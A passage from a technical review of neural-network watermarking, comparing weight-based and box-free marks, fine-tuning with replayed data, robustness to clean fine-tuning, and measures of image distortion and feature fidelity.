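Uchida and colleagues attribute this to networks having far more weights than they need. Many different settings of the weights solve the task about equally well, and training can find one that also encodes the mark. They also tried embedding the mark without training on the task, by directly editing a finished network's weights with a penalty for moving them far. An edit that made every bit readable raised the error to 10.57%. A gentler edit kept the error at 8.52% but left about a third of the bits wrong.

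Adding the mark during further training worked much better. The error was 7.70%, compared with 7.66% after the same extra training without a mark. This training reused the original data, a form of replay. *Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (2018) also reports that both of the white-box methods it covers, and three of the four black-box methods, preserved accuracy.

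The accuracy figures therefore don't clearly favor output marks over weight marks, and decibels for images can't be converted into error rates for classifiers anyway. Weight marks are gentler in one respect, because the owner doesn't have to add anything to the outputs. However, a separate embedding network guarantees that the host model itself is unchanged on every input, whereas the evidence that a weight mark preserves the model's function comes from tests. A self-watermarked model lacks this guarantee and also has to alter its images.

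### What counts as intrusive

In *NWaaS*, An and colleagues call existing watermarks "inherently intrusive" and define all three families (white-box, black-box and box-free) as replacing the original model with a modified one. For simplicity, their definitions consider only changes to the parameters. These definitions are accurate for weight marks, trigger-based marks and self-watermarked models.

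*NWaaS* treats the host model in box-free watermarking as the embedder of the mark, which does not fit methods that use a separate embedding network. In two other papers, An and colleagues describe the host model and the embedder as separate. In *Decoder Gradient Shield*, they train the embedding and extraction networks and leave the host model "untouched". In the extended version, they credit Zhang and colleagues with separating the model's operation from the embedding of the mark.

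Whether marking changes the model depends on what "the model" means. If it means everything behind the interface, the marked model is M′(x) = E(M(x), m), and adding E changes the model's structure and outputs even though every weight in M stays the same. If it means only M, nothing has changed. I think the second reading is more useful for an owner who worries about damaging an expensive network, and the first for a customer who cares about the images.

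The objections in *NWaaS* also don't apply equally to all box-free methods. *NWaaS* objects that watermarking causes small distortions, citing Zhang's later design, which uses a separate embedding network. That example shows changes in the images and their features, but doesn't show that the model's weights changed. *NWaaS* also objects that even slight changes to a large model can have unpredictable effects, and that fine-tuning gets more expensive as models grow. This applies to self-watermarked models, but not to designs that train a separate network and leave the host model out of the training.

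The last objection is that when an outside company returns a modified model, the owner cannot easily tell whether the changes contain only a watermark or also a hidden vulnerability. If a separate network embeds the watermark instead, the owner can confirm that the host model's file matches the original, but still has to trust the embedding network, which handles every image.

Unchanged weights do little to help the customer, who receives only y and cannot measure how far it departs from b. An error of one or two levels per pixel rarely matters to someone looking at a photograph, but it could matter to someone who subtracts one X-ray from another to look for faint changes, because the two marks may not cancel out. A customer who trains another model on the images may also pass the mark on to that model, even if the owner permits the training. *NWaaS* proposes ShadowMark, which avoids these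 problems by leaving ordinary outputs unmarked.

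## How does fine-tuning with replayed training data preserve a model's function?

To make a finished host model watermark its own outputs, the owner has to train it further, which can damage what it already does well. Each update changes weights that the old task also uses. If the training loss measures only the new task, it does not penalize changes that ruin the old one, and performance on the old task can collapse quickly, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

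If an owner trained a deraining network only on the extraction loss, the network could lose its ability to remove rain. That loss is low whenever the extraction network D extracts the right mark, regardless of what the picture shows, so the deraining network could minimize it by returning the same marked picture for every photograph.

Replaying the original training data during fine-tuning preserves the model's function because the updates have to keep the error on the original task low while they improve the watermark. The owner can also train the new version to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of the unmarked model, and some methods do this instead of replaying the data.

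### The combined objective

Let M be the frozen, unmarked model and M′ the copy that the owner is training. For an original input x with the correct answer t, the full objective is

L = task(M′(x), t) + β · distance(M′(x), M(x)) + λ · mark(D(M′(x)), m)

The task term is the loss from the model's original training. The distance term, or retention term, penalises any departure from the old model's output, including departures that don't affect the task term. Some researchers call very close agreement with the unmarked model deep fidelity. The mark term measures how badly D reads the mark m. For a string of bits, it is usually binary cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that D gives to each correct bit. A bit adds 0.105 to the loss if that probability is 0.9, and 0.693 if it is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

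Most methods freeze D, so the training signal passes back through it to the weights of M′ without changing D. Fei and colleagues freeze it to rule out a trivial solution, presumably the one in which D returns m for every image.

A single pixel shows how the terms pull against each other. Suppose the correct value is 120, the old model returns 122, and the mark would be easiest to read at 126. With squared errors, the loss for this pixel is

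(y − 120)² + β · (y − 122)² + λ · (y − 126)²

and the best y is the weighted average of the three values. Without the mark term and with β = 1, that is 121. With β = λ = 1 it is 122.7, and with λ = 4 it is 124.3. The mark term therefore pulls against both of the others. The task and retention terms also disagree wherever the old model makes a mistake, because one of them corrects the mistake and the other preserves it.

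The example overstates the conflict because D reads the whole image and many different images give the same reading, so training can put the mark where the other two terms penalise it least. It also understates the conflict because the output pixels of a real network all depend on the same weights. They can't be adjusted independently, and a weight change that improves one image may worsen another.

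### Which terms the published methods use

None of the main published methods uses all three terms. Wu and colleagues' joint training has only a task term and a mark term. It starts without a trained model, so there is no existing function to preserve, and the model learns its task from the training data as usual.

They tested this on five tasks, with training sets of between 380 and 180,000 images, and compared example outputs from marked and unmarked networks. When the mark was a colour picture, SSIM ranged from 0.955 for colorization to 0.718 for semantic segmentation, where each kind of object is shown in one flat colour. SSIM heavily penalizes texture in flat areas, which may explain the lowest score. The marked and unmarked networks were also trained separately, so their outputs would have differed somewhat even without a mark.

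An owner with a finished model can add a watermark by fine-tuning it. Lin and colleagues froze their extraction network and compared two ways of putting a 200-bit mark into CycleGAN. Training a marked CycleGAN from scratch took about three days on one GPU and gave a bit accuracy of 97.5 to 99.0%. Fine-tuning a finished, unmarked CycleGAN for 2,000 steps took six hours on top of its original training and gave 97.9 to 98.9%. They judged image quality by eye and saw no serious harm.

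Lin and colleagues found that fine-tuning for too long can reduce bit accuracy. When they continued to 200 epochs (passes through the training data), apparently with the same objective, it fell to around 65%. The model trained from scratch did not have this problem, and they do not explain the difference.

In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) replace the task term with a retention term and fine-tune only the decoder of an image generator. They compress an ordinary image into a latent, then rebuild it with both the original and the fine-tuned decoder. The loss is the mark term plus 2.0 times the perceptual distance between the two rebuilt images. This distance accounts for the fact that people notice small changes less in some parts of an image than in others, which Fernandez and colleagues consider essential for hiding the mark.

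The procedure takes 100 steps with four images each, or about one minute on one GPU. It doesn't change the diffusion process, so the content of the images stays the same and only the final rendering changes. Fernandez and colleagues report that FID is unaffected and that people cannot tell the marked images from the originals, although the later test by Abud and colleagues found a small drop in quality scores assigned by a neural network.

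Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *PTW*, need no training data at all. Their method, Pivotal Tuning Watermarking, clones a GAN's generator G and freezes the original. Both versions receive the same list of random numbers z, and training minimises

L = LPIPS(G(z; w₀), G(z; w₁)) + λ · mark

where w₀ are the frozen weights and w₁ the new ones. LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a trained network. The procedure takes less than an hour, while earlier methods that train a marked generator from scratch need more than a month of GPU time.

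The method can work without data because the generator's only input is random numbers, and the owner can draw as many as needed from the same distribution that users draw from. A deraining network takes photographs as input, so its owner would still need realistic rainy pictures, but not the matching dry ones, because the frozen model supplies the targets.

| Method | What it trains | What preserves the function | Data needed for marking |
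|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Host model and extraction network, from scratch | Task term | Full training set |
| Lin and colleagues | Both CycleGAN generators | Task term | Full training set |
| Fei and colleagues | Whole generator or image-processing network | Task term | Full training set |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Decoder only | Retention term | Fewer than 500 images |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum | A copy of the whole generator | Retention term | None |

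Only the methods of Fei and colleagues and the fine-tuned version of CycleGAN use replay in the strict sense, which means training a finished model further on its original data.

### Why later training erases the mark

Suppose a thief takes the marked model and continues training it on clean data, with the task term alone. When the owner's training ended near a minimum of the combined loss, the pulls of the terms roughly cancelled. With only a task and a mark term, this means

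∇task = −λ · ∇mark

where ∇ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two terms conflict, neither side of this equation is zero. Once the thief drops the mark term, the pull of the task term is unopposed, and the first update already moves the weights away from the mark. In the example above, the pixel moves back toward 120.

A box-free mark changes the output images, and the clean targets do not contain it, so the task loss penalizes the mark as it would a leftover streak of rain. Fei and colleagues say box-free marks are fragile because the owner fits the model to a distribution of marked images, and training on clean data shifts it back. A mark in the weights does not have this particular weakness, because the task loss may not penalize it.

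This is catastrophic forgetting again, with the mark as the old task. Even without a thief, the mark could weaken by accident when a customer adapts a licensed model to new pictures or when the owner updates the model. The owner therefore has to include the mark term in every later update.

An experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how strong the effect of clean targets can be. CycleGAN has two generators, for example one that turns summer photographs into winter ones and one that does the reverse. Its task loss includes a cycle check and an identity check. In the cycle check, a summer photograph translated to winter and back should match the original. In the identity check, a winter photograph should pass through the summer-to-winter generator unchanged. Both checks compare outputs with clean photographs, so they train the generators not to add a mark.

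Lin and colleagues therefore use three mark terms, one each for ordinary translations, the cycle check and the identity check. Bit accuracy fell from about 98% to between 58% and 60% when they left out the term for the cycle check, and to between 62% and 66% when they left out the term for the identity check. Clean targets in one part of the training were enough to nearly erase the mark everywhere, even though in both cases they kept the term for ordinary translations, which are the images a verifier would examine.

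Fei and colleagues measured how fast fine-tuning removes a watermark from a finished model. They watermarked StyleGAN2, a face generator, with two earlier methods, then fine-tuned it on its original training set without the watermark term in the loss. Both watermarks were gone after about 100 steps.

### Making the mark harder to forget

Fei and colleagues took their remedy from research on catastrophic forgetting in classifiers. They look for weights in a "wide flat minimum", a broad region where the mark loss stays low even if the weights change. Suppose two settings of a weight both give a mark loss of zero, but the loss rises as 100d² around the first and as d² around the second, where d is the distance from the minimum. If clean fine-tuning moves the weight by 0.1, the mark loss becomes 1 at the first setting and 0.01 at the second.

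To find such a region, they add random noise to the weights during the marking itself. At every step they draw k noise vectors δᵢ, with each entry between −b and b, and update the weights w by

w ← w − (α/k) · [∇mark(w + δ₁) + … + ∇mark(w + δₖ)] − η · ∇task(w)

where α and η set the step sizes. The mark has to stay readable in all k disturbed versions of the model, while the task term applies only to the undisturbed one. The mark should then survive as long as later training moves the weights by less than about b. Fei and colleagues use k = 4.

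They first trained each model to convergence without a mark, then fine-tuned it with both terms. The table compares the result with their earlier method, which uses the same kind of objective but without the noise.

| Model and task | Quality measure | No mark | Earlier method | Wide flat minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, generating faces | FID (lower is better) | 5.28 | 5.16 | 5.36 |
| StarGAN v2, editing faces | FID (lower is better) | 13.81 | 13.53 | 13.91 |
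| MPRNet, removing noise | PSNR (higher is better) | 39.70 dB | 39.39 dB | 39.24 dB |
| CFSRCNN, enlarging photographs | PSNR (higher is better) | 25.92 dB | 23.86 dB | 23.61 dB |

Replay preserved the function well in the first three models. It did much worse in CFSRCNN, whose typical error rose by about 30%, from 12.9 to 16.8 levels per pixel. Fei and colleagues call the impact acceptable, but people who use the model to sharpen photographs may well disagree. Most of the increase also occurred with the earlier method, so it comes from the mark and not from the noise. Replaying the training data evidently doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its function, because it only penalizes losing the function during training, and a large enough mark term can outweigh that penalty.

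The noise greatly improved the watermark's survival. After about 5,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, StyleGAN2 still had a bit accuracy of just over 0.80. Fei and colleagues calculate that this is enough to keep the rates of false alarms and missed marks between one in a thousand and one in ten thousand. On the two image-processing networks, bit accuracy after fine-tuning was 0.70, while the earlier method scored about 0.50, no better than guessing. An accuracy of 0.70 is only just enough for error rates of 1% on a single image. Pooling many images would lower these rates, provided the misread bits are not the same ones every time.

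These tests used ordinary fine-tuning, but a thief can do more. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe robustness as a game in which the attacker receives the marked generator's weights and a small set of clean photographs, and must produce 50,000 images that look good but fail verification. The set has to be small because someone with plenty of data and computing power could train their own generator.

Lukas and Kerschbaum built attacks to remove watermarks, and 200 clean photographs, about 0.3% of the generator's training set, were enough to do so with negligible loss of image quality. They conclude that watermarks of this kind, including their own, cannot withstand an attacker who controls the weights. Attackers with only API access did worse, at least when they had no high-quality generator of their own.

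Fei and colleagues introduced the wide flat minimum method later and did not test it against these attacks. They write that an attacker must raise FID to around 300 to remove the watermark, which makes the model useless, but that figure comes from crude changes to the weights, such as pruning them and adding noise. Clean fine-tuning lowered bit accuracy from 0.999 to about 0.80 in 5,000 steps, so an attacker who fine-tunes for longer might not need a more sophisticated method.

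The other methods offer less to compare. Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker can only use the API, so they test edited images and surrogate models, not changes to the marked model's weights. Fei and colleagues say that papers on box-free marks rarely investigate attacks on the model itself.

### Does replay trade off against robustness?

An and colleagues write in *NWaaS* that owners typically control fidelity by fine-tuning with replayed training data, and that this "usually forms a trade-off" with robustness. In support, they cite the joint training of Wu and colleagues and a 2024 article. The article appears to be the journal version of the 2021 redesign in which Zhang and colleagues hide a coloured line drawing along the edges of a picture.

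Neither method involves replay. Wu and colleagues' model has no earlier function to protect from forgetting. Their weight θ balances the task against how well the mark can be read before any attack, not against its robustness. They made the mark robust to cropping and noise by adding tampered images to the training.

Zhang and colleagues embed the mark with a separate network and do not retrain the host model, so the host model keeps its original function. The 2021 version describes the trade-off that λ controls but does not plot it. They measured how close the marked images were to the clean ones (37.86 dB on average) and how often they could read the mark in the outputs of surrogate models. They also fine-tuned a surrogate on clean data, using as many images as it was first trained on, and could still read the mark in 78% of its outputs. The surrogate represents a thief's copy that learned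 the mark from marked images, so this test did not cover a host model fine-tuned by its owner.

Comparing the redesign with the group's older method hints at a trade-off. The newer mark survives cropping and rotation, which the older one does not, but its PSNR on deraining is more than 3 dB lower. However, Zhang and colleagues also changed the kind of mark, the loss and the training images, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop in PSNR is due to the extra robustness.

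The experiments of Fei and colleagues are better evidence, because their method does fine-tune a finished model on its original data. They varied the size of the noise, b, and measured both fidelity and survival on StyleGAN2. With k = 4 they found:

| Noise range b | FID after marking | Bit accuracy after marking | Bit accuracy after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.28 | 0.999 | 0.646 |
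| 0.3 | 5.48 | 0.999 | 0.733 |
| 1.0 | 5.36 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| 3.0 | 5.51 | 0.971 | 0.724 |
| 5.0 | 8.10 | 0.957 | 0.615 |
| 10.0 | 11.60 | 0.945 | 0.581 |

In the table, greater robustness did not always come with lower fidelity. From 0.1 to 1.0, survival improved a lot while FID hardly changed, and its small ups and downs look like chance. Beyond 1.0, both got worse.

Fei and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. First, with very large noise, training no longer finds weights that keep the mark fully readable, so accuracy is lower before any attack begins. Second, large noise pushes the weights far from their usual distribution, where the task loss has steeper gradients, so clean fine-tuning moves the weights out of the flat region faster. An owner who trains with too much noise in order to make the mark robust can therefore end up with a worse model and a weaker mark.

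There may still be a small trade-off between robustness and fidelity, since the wide flat minimum worsens FID by about 0.2 on StyleGAN2 and loses 0.15 to 0.25 dB on the image-processing networks compared with the earlier method. Fei and colleagues also didn't test replay directly, because they varied the noise, not the weight of the task term or the amount of original data. The claim in *NWaaS* is plausible for watermarks in general, since λ sets the balance between the strength of the mark and the quality of the images. But the works that paper cites don't support the claim for replay, and the closest available measurements show a wide range in which the owner gains robustness with almost no loss of quality.

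### What replay costs the owner

The first drawback is that replay requires access to the training data. A company that trained its own model may still have the full set, but one that bought a finished model usually doesn't, and a hospital may no longer have permission to use its patients' X-rays. Replaying only part of the data is easier but gives less protection, because the task term doesn't measure damage on inputs that aren't replayed.

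A retention term only partly solves this problem. It trains the new model to match the old model's outputs, so the owner no longer needs correct answers, but the training covers only the inputs that the owner supplies.

Fine-tuning a model to add a watermark takes little computation compared with the original training. Fernandez and colleagues estimate that training the image generator Stable Diffusion cost about 600,000 dollars, while marking it with their method, Stable Signature, takes a minute. The gap between methods grows when each customer needs a different mark. For a thousand customers, Stable Signature would take about 17 hours on one GPU, while Pivotal Tuning Watermarking, at up to an hour each, could take six weeks. Training for a wide flat minimum adds computation to every step, because it runs four disturbed versions of the model as well as the normal one. A retention term adds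 both computation and memory use, because a second, frozen copy of the model has to process every training input.

Newer designs mostly save effort by training fewer parameters. *AngelFingerprint* and *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, for example, train only small LoRA modules. Full fine-tuning is still used, though. In their 2026 overview, An and colleagues still describe the methods of Lin and of Fei, which freeze the extraction network, as more efficient than joint training.

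An owner who leaves the marking to an outside company takes a further risk, because replay requires giving that company the model's weights and training data, the two things a thief would most want. *NWaaS* adds that the company would also hold the secret keys for verification, so the safety of the owner's evidence would depend on the security of the company's servers.

How much the owner has to hand over depends on the method. With a retention term, the company needs the weights but not the original data. With Stable Signature, it would need only the decoder and the matching encoder, so the owner could keep the diffusion model, by far the most expensive part to train, in-house. The owner could then compare the old and new decoders to detect a general loss of quality, but not a hidden response to some rare input that the owner never thought to try.

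## What do image-level and feature-level measurements of distortion show?

The most direct way to measure what a watermark does to an image is to subtract the unmarked version from the marked one, if the owner has both. For box-free marks, the difference is usually one to five grey levels per pixel. A difference this small can still form a pattern that a viewer can see or a detector can find, and a model can keep its accuracy even if its internal computation changes. Researchers therefore also examine the image's frequencies, the features another network computes from it, and the features inside the host model.

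### How far the pixels move

Zhang and colleagues report results for eight combinations of task and logo for their 2021 design, each averaged over 100 test images. The last column of the table converts PSNR into a typical (root-mean-square) error in grey levels, calculated as 255 · 10^(−PSNR/20).

| Task | Logo | PSNR | SSIM | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing ribs from X-rays | IEEE | 47.29 dB | 0.99 | 1.1 |
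| Removing ribs from X-rays | Flower | 46.36 dB | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Removing ribs from X-rays | QR code | 44.35 dB | 0.99 | 1.5 |
| Removing rain | Lena (a portrait) | 42.50 dB | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| Removing rain | IEEE | 41.76 dB | 0.98 | 2.1 |
| Removing rain | Flower | 41.21 dB | 0.99 | 2.2 |
| Removing rain | Peppers | 40.91 dB | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| Removing rain | QR code | 40.24 dB | 0.98 | 2.5 |

The extraction network recovered the logo from every test image. Distortion depended more on the task than on the logo, since even the worst X-ray result was better than the best photograph result. The QR code caused the most distortion in both tasks, but more detailed logos didn't always cause more distortion. On photographs, the portrait caused less than the plain IEEE logo.

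The size of the logo hardly mattered either. Zhang and colleagues shrank the IEEE logo to as little as 32 pixels across and padded it with white, and PSNR stayed between 46.9 and 48.1 dB with no steady trend. This makes sense if the networks only have to signal that one fixed logo is present. When they trained one pair of networks to handle ten logos, PSNR on the X-rays fell from 47.76 to 41.87 dB, which doubles the typical error from about 1 to 2 levels. (The single-logo result is 47.29 dB in one of their tables and 47.76 dB in another. They don't explain the gap, but half a decibel could easily come from training the networks twice.)

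Zhang and colleagues report that their later structure-consistency method, which ties the mark to edges in the picture, achieved a PSNR of 37.86 dB and an SSIM of 0.97 on derained photographs. This PSNR corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 3.3 levels on a 0–255 scale.

All of these measures are averages, and an average can hide a visible flaw. An error of 1.1 levels on every pixel gives 47.3 dB. An otherwise perfect copy with one patch, 26 pixels square, that is 11 levels too bright gives the same value. Most people would miss the uniform error but could well see the patch against a plain grey background.

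PSNR and SSIM can also rank methods differently. Zhang and colleagues hid 64 bits in X-rays with HiDDeN, an early neural network for hiding data in images, and with a classical method that adds faint patterns to blocks of the image. The classical method had a better PSNR than the more faithful version of HiDDeN (40.81 dB against 37.23 dB) but a worse SSIM (0.95 against 0.97). Its changes were smaller on average but distorted local structure more.

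### Residuals and histograms

A residual image shows where the watermark changed the original. Researchers subtract the unmarked image from the marked one and multiply the difference, usually by ten, so that small changes are easy to see. Zhang and colleagues saw remnants of the mark, which an attacker might use, in the residuals of the classical method, but no trace of the logo in the residuals of their own. They conclude that their embedding network does more than add a faint copy of the logo.

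This is good evidence against one simple way of embedding the mark, but it doesn't show that the residual contains no information. In the experiment described earlier, An and colleagues found that an extraction network can recover the whole mark from a residual that looks like meaningless texture. A residual can also look blank when the change is visible. *MT-Mark* (2025) compares several recent watermarks whose residuals are nearly black and impossible to tell apart by eye. ColorVideoVDP, a model of human colour vision, still detected subtle colour shifts in them.

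Zhang and colleagues also compared histograms, which count how many pixels have each grey value. For a derained photograph carrying the flower, the histogram was almost identical to that of the unmarked photograph. This rules out a general brightening or a loss of contrast, but little else, because a histogram does not record where the pixels are. For example, reversing a strip with values 100, 120, 140 and 160 leaves its histogram unchanged, yet the PSNR between the two strips is only 15 dB.

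### High-frequency artifacts

PSNR also ignores how coarse or fine a change is. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness to patterns that alternate from one pixel to the next. With the standard scaling, the transform preserves the total squared error:

sum of (pixel changes)² = sum of (DCT coefficient changes)²

PSNR depends only on the total squared error, not on how that error is distributed across frequencies. Raising every pixel by one level gives 48.1 dB, and so does raising and lowering alternate pixels by one level in a checkerboard. Brightening the image changes only the lowest-frequency coefficient, where a photograph already has most of its energy. The checkerboard adds energy at the highest frequencies, where a photograph has very little, so it stands out in the spectrum even if nobody can see it in the picture.

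A different group, Zhang and colleagues in *Generative Model Watermarking Suppressing High-Frequency Artifacts*, looked for such traces in three earlier box-free methods, including the 2021 design and Wu and colleagues' self-watermarked model. They applied each method to a network that paints anime drawings and averaged the DCT spectra of the test images. The spectra of the original drawings were smooth, while those of all three sets of marked images had a clear grid at high frequencies.

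The network's unmarked outputs also had a grid, though a fainter one. A grid therefore doesn't prove that an image is watermarked, because an image network can produce one without a watermark. Zhang and colleagues attribute the grid to the shrinking and enlarging of images and to the mark itself, which embedding networks tend to write as fine detail.

Shrinking causes trouble because fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 0 and 1 and a network keeps every second pixel. The result is all 0s or all 1s, depending on where it starts. The fixed blur described earlier prevents this. Its weights in each direction are

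(1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1) / 32

On the alternating row, the weights that fall on 1s always add up to 16/32, so every blurred pixel is 0.5 and the false pattern disappears.

Enlarging needs a different remedy, because too much blurring would soften the images. A common enlarging layer spreads each value over several output pixels, and these contributions overlap unevenly, which creates a checkerboard pattern. Zhang and colleagues instead copy each pixel to its new neighbours and then apply an ordinary convolution. They add a blur only to the final enlarging layer.

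With these changes, the grid disappeared from the average spectra. PSNR was 35.0 to 35.3 dB for the painting task and 41.0 to 41.9 dB for a style-transfer task, with SSIM of at least 0.986. The typical error in the painting task, about 4.5 levels, is larger than in any of the eight cases above, even though the spectrum is cleaner. A clean spectrum can therefore occur with a modest PSNR, but the comparison doesn't show that removing the grid lowers PSNR, because the tasks differ.

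Zhang and colleagues judge the spectra by eye, but they also ran a quantitative test. They transformed each 256-by-256 marked image, kept the 196-by-196 block of lowest frequencies, set the other 41% of coefficients to zero, and tried to extract the mark. The table gives their results for the painting task, with PSNR measured between the extracted logo and the true one.

| Method | Portrait logo before filtering | After | Wrong bits in a black-and-white logo before filtering | After |
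|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 design | 35.2 dB | 12.7 dB | 0.27% | 53% |
| Wu and colleagues | 26.2 dB | 16.5 dB | 0.31% | 42% |
| Earlier method based on human vision | 29.3 dB | 10.3 dB | 0.15% | 57% |
| Anti-aliased network | 50.7 dB | 48.6 dB | 0% | 0.02% |

The older marks depended almost entirely on fine detail, and reading them without it was about as accurate as guessing. Part of the new network's advantage may come from its training, because Zhang and colleagues also trained it on resized and JPEG-compressed images. Resizing and compression both remove fine detail, so this training favored marks that depended less on it.

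A grid matters because other people can look for it. *AWPD* (2026) describes a detector designed to recognise whether an image carries any invisible watermark, without knowing which method made it. The detector relies on "dense high-frequency spectral anomalies" and is less reliable on marks that change only scattered pixels or only the last bit of each value. A service could therefore send out images with an excellent PSNR and still reveal to an attacker which ones are marked.

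### Turning images into points

Feature-level measurements compare what a neural network computes from the two images. VGG, the object-recognition network that Zhang and colleagues use in their 2021 training loss, passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Later layers respond to larger shapes and parts of objects.

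An image's features are the responses of one layer, written as a long list. For a 256-by-256 image, the layer in the 2021 loss produces 128 maps of 128 by 128 values, or about 2.1 million numbers. Treated as coordinates, these numbers make the image a point in a space with 2.1 million dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how differently the layer responds to the two images.

Nobody can draw such a space, so researchers often use t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, to arrange the points on a flat page. It first turns the distances d between feature points into probabilities that one point would pick another as its neighbour:

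p(j|i) = exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / sum over k ≠ i of exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

The width σᵢ is different for each point, so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, which the user chooses. Averaging p(j|i) and p(i|j), and dividing by the number of points, gives one value pᵢⱼ for each pair. The method then places the points on the page at random, computes similar probabilities from the distances e between them there, and moves them to make the two sets agree:

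qᵢⱼ = (1 + e²ᵢⱼ)⁻¹ / sum over all pairs of (1 + e²)⁻¹

loss = sum over all pairs of pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

The loss is high when close neighbours end up far apart. It is much less sensitive to the placement of points that were never close, so the gaps between groups on the page mean little.

The formula for p also discards the scale of the data. If every distance becomes a hundred times larger, each σᵢ grows by the same factor and the picture stays the same. Adding a constant to every squared distance has no effect either, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number. For example, if the squared distance is 1 between points in the same group and 4 between points in different groups, points in different groups are twice as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 1,000 to both squared distances reduces that difference to 0.15%, but the optimal picture stays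 the same.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that any t-SNE plot with clear clusters could have come from strongly separated data or from data whose groups are separated as weakly as one likes. t-SNE can also hide real groups. In one example, a dataset that splits easily into two clusters, apart from one specially placed point, appears as a single blob.

### What the picture of marked features shows

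*NWaaS*, by An and colleagues, argues that box-free watermarking distorts a model's outputs. A figure in the paper compares images before and after marking with the structure-consistency method. One part plots the VGG features of both sets using t-SNE, and the other shows the difference between the images, amplified ten times. The paper concludes that the method degrades the output distribution and image fidelity, which makes the service worse for users and affects evaluations of the model.

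The figure supports a modest version of this claim. The PSNR of 37.86 dB already showed that marking changes the pixels, and the figure shows that it also changes VGG's features. Otherwise, each marked image would land almost on top of its original.

The t-SNE plot cannot show how much the features change, because t-SNE doesn't preserve distances and An and colleagues don't report any. They also don't test whether the pattern depends on the number of images or on the random starting positions. They report no task score, such as how well the marked photographs match the correct rain-free ones, and no test with viewers, so the claim about users' experience goes further than the evidence.

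The result also may not hold for methods that directly penalise changes in features during training. The 2021 design does this with VGG's features, but the structure-consistency method has only pixel and adversarial terms in its embedding loss, so some change in the features is to be expected.

A few numbers would answer the question better than the picture. With f for the features, b for an unmarked image and y for its marked version, the owner could compute

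r = average distance between f(y) and f(b) / average distance between f(b) and f(b′)

where b′ is a different unmarked image. A ratio of 0.01 would mean that marking moves an image only 1% as far as the typical distance between two unrelated pictures. The owner could also compress the same images with JPEG until they reach the same PSNR and measure r again, to see whether the watermark disturbs the features more than an ordinary change of the same size.

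### Deep fidelity: the same accuracy with different features

VGG's features describe only the output images, not how the host model produced them. *Deep Fidelity in DNN Watermarking* (Hua and Teoh, 2022) studies the host model's own features. It covers trigger-based watermarks in image classifiers, where fidelity usually means unchanged accuracy on ordinary images. Hua also co-wrote *NWaaS*.

They begin with a classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its next-to-last layer has just two neurons, so they can plot each image's two features directly, without t-SNE. The unmarked network was 99.47% accurate. They trained a second network from scratch on the same digits plus a set of triggers, and it scored 99.41%, which would be six more mistakes on MNIST's usual 10,000 test images.

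The features, however, were arranged completely differently. In the unmarked network the 3s lay next to the 5s, so a badly written 3 was likely to be read as a 5, whereas in the marked network the 3s lay next to the 7s. The two networks would therefore make different mistakes at almost the same rate.

This comparison shows that accuracy can't reveal a rearrangement of the features, whatever its cause. It doesn't show that the watermark rearranged them. Hua and Teoh attribute the change to the random starting weights and the random order of the training images, which would also differ between two unmarked networks.

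Hua and Teoh therefore propose a stricter standard, deep fidelity, under which the marked model must preserve both the features of the training data and the decision boundary of the host model. They split a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns image i into a list of numbers zᵢ, and a last layer with weights W, which turns those numbers into a probability for each class:

probabilities = softmax(Wᵀzᵢ)

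Softmax makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. To preserve the boundary, Hua and Teoh freeze W during the marking. To preserve the features, they add one of two losses, where ẑ comes from the unmarked model and z̃ from the marked one:

feature loss = sum over i of ‖z̃ᵢ − ẑᵢ‖²

probability loss = sum over i of KL[softmax(Wᵀẑᵢ) ‖ softmax(Wᵀz̃ᵢ)]

The feature loss is the squared distance that each image moves in feature space. The probability loss uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. If the unmarked model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the marked model gives 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037.

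The feature loss is stricter than the probability loss. Features can change in a direction that doesn't affect the last layer's output, which leaves every probability unchanged and the probability loss at zero. Freezing the last layer without using either loss gives an even weaker guarantee. The decision boundary stays fixed in feature space, but an image's features can still move across it.

The full objective is the error on the triggers plus the feature loss multiplied by a weight β. The version with the probability loss has its own weight. Both losses are retention terms in the sense of the previous section, so the owner needs the original training images but not their labels.

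Hua and Teoh compared seven ways of fine-tuning a trained classifier to learn 100 triggers, which were images of random noise with random labels. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary images and the average feature loss for MNIST and for CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs in 100 classes. The MNIST network again has two features, and the CIFAR-100 network has 640. The feature losses are not comparable between the two datasets because the networks and the scales of their features differ.

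| What training may change | MNIST accuracy | MNIST feature loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 feature loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmarked model) | 99.32% | – | 75.50% | – |
| Last layer only | 99.11% | 0 | 74.64% | 0 |
| All layers | 99.24% | 29,062 | 74.64% | 59.1 |
| All layers, with a penalty on weight changes | 99.29% | 688 | 72.23% | 33.3 |
| All but the last layer | 99.16% | 20,755 | 75.36% | 98.0 |
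| All but the last, with a penalty on weight changes | 99.29% | 873 | 72.41% | 28.2 |
| All but the last, with the feature loss | 99.30% | 0.40 | 75.73% | 1.5 |
| All but the last, with the probability loss | 99.36% | 11.5 | 75.77% | 16.3 |

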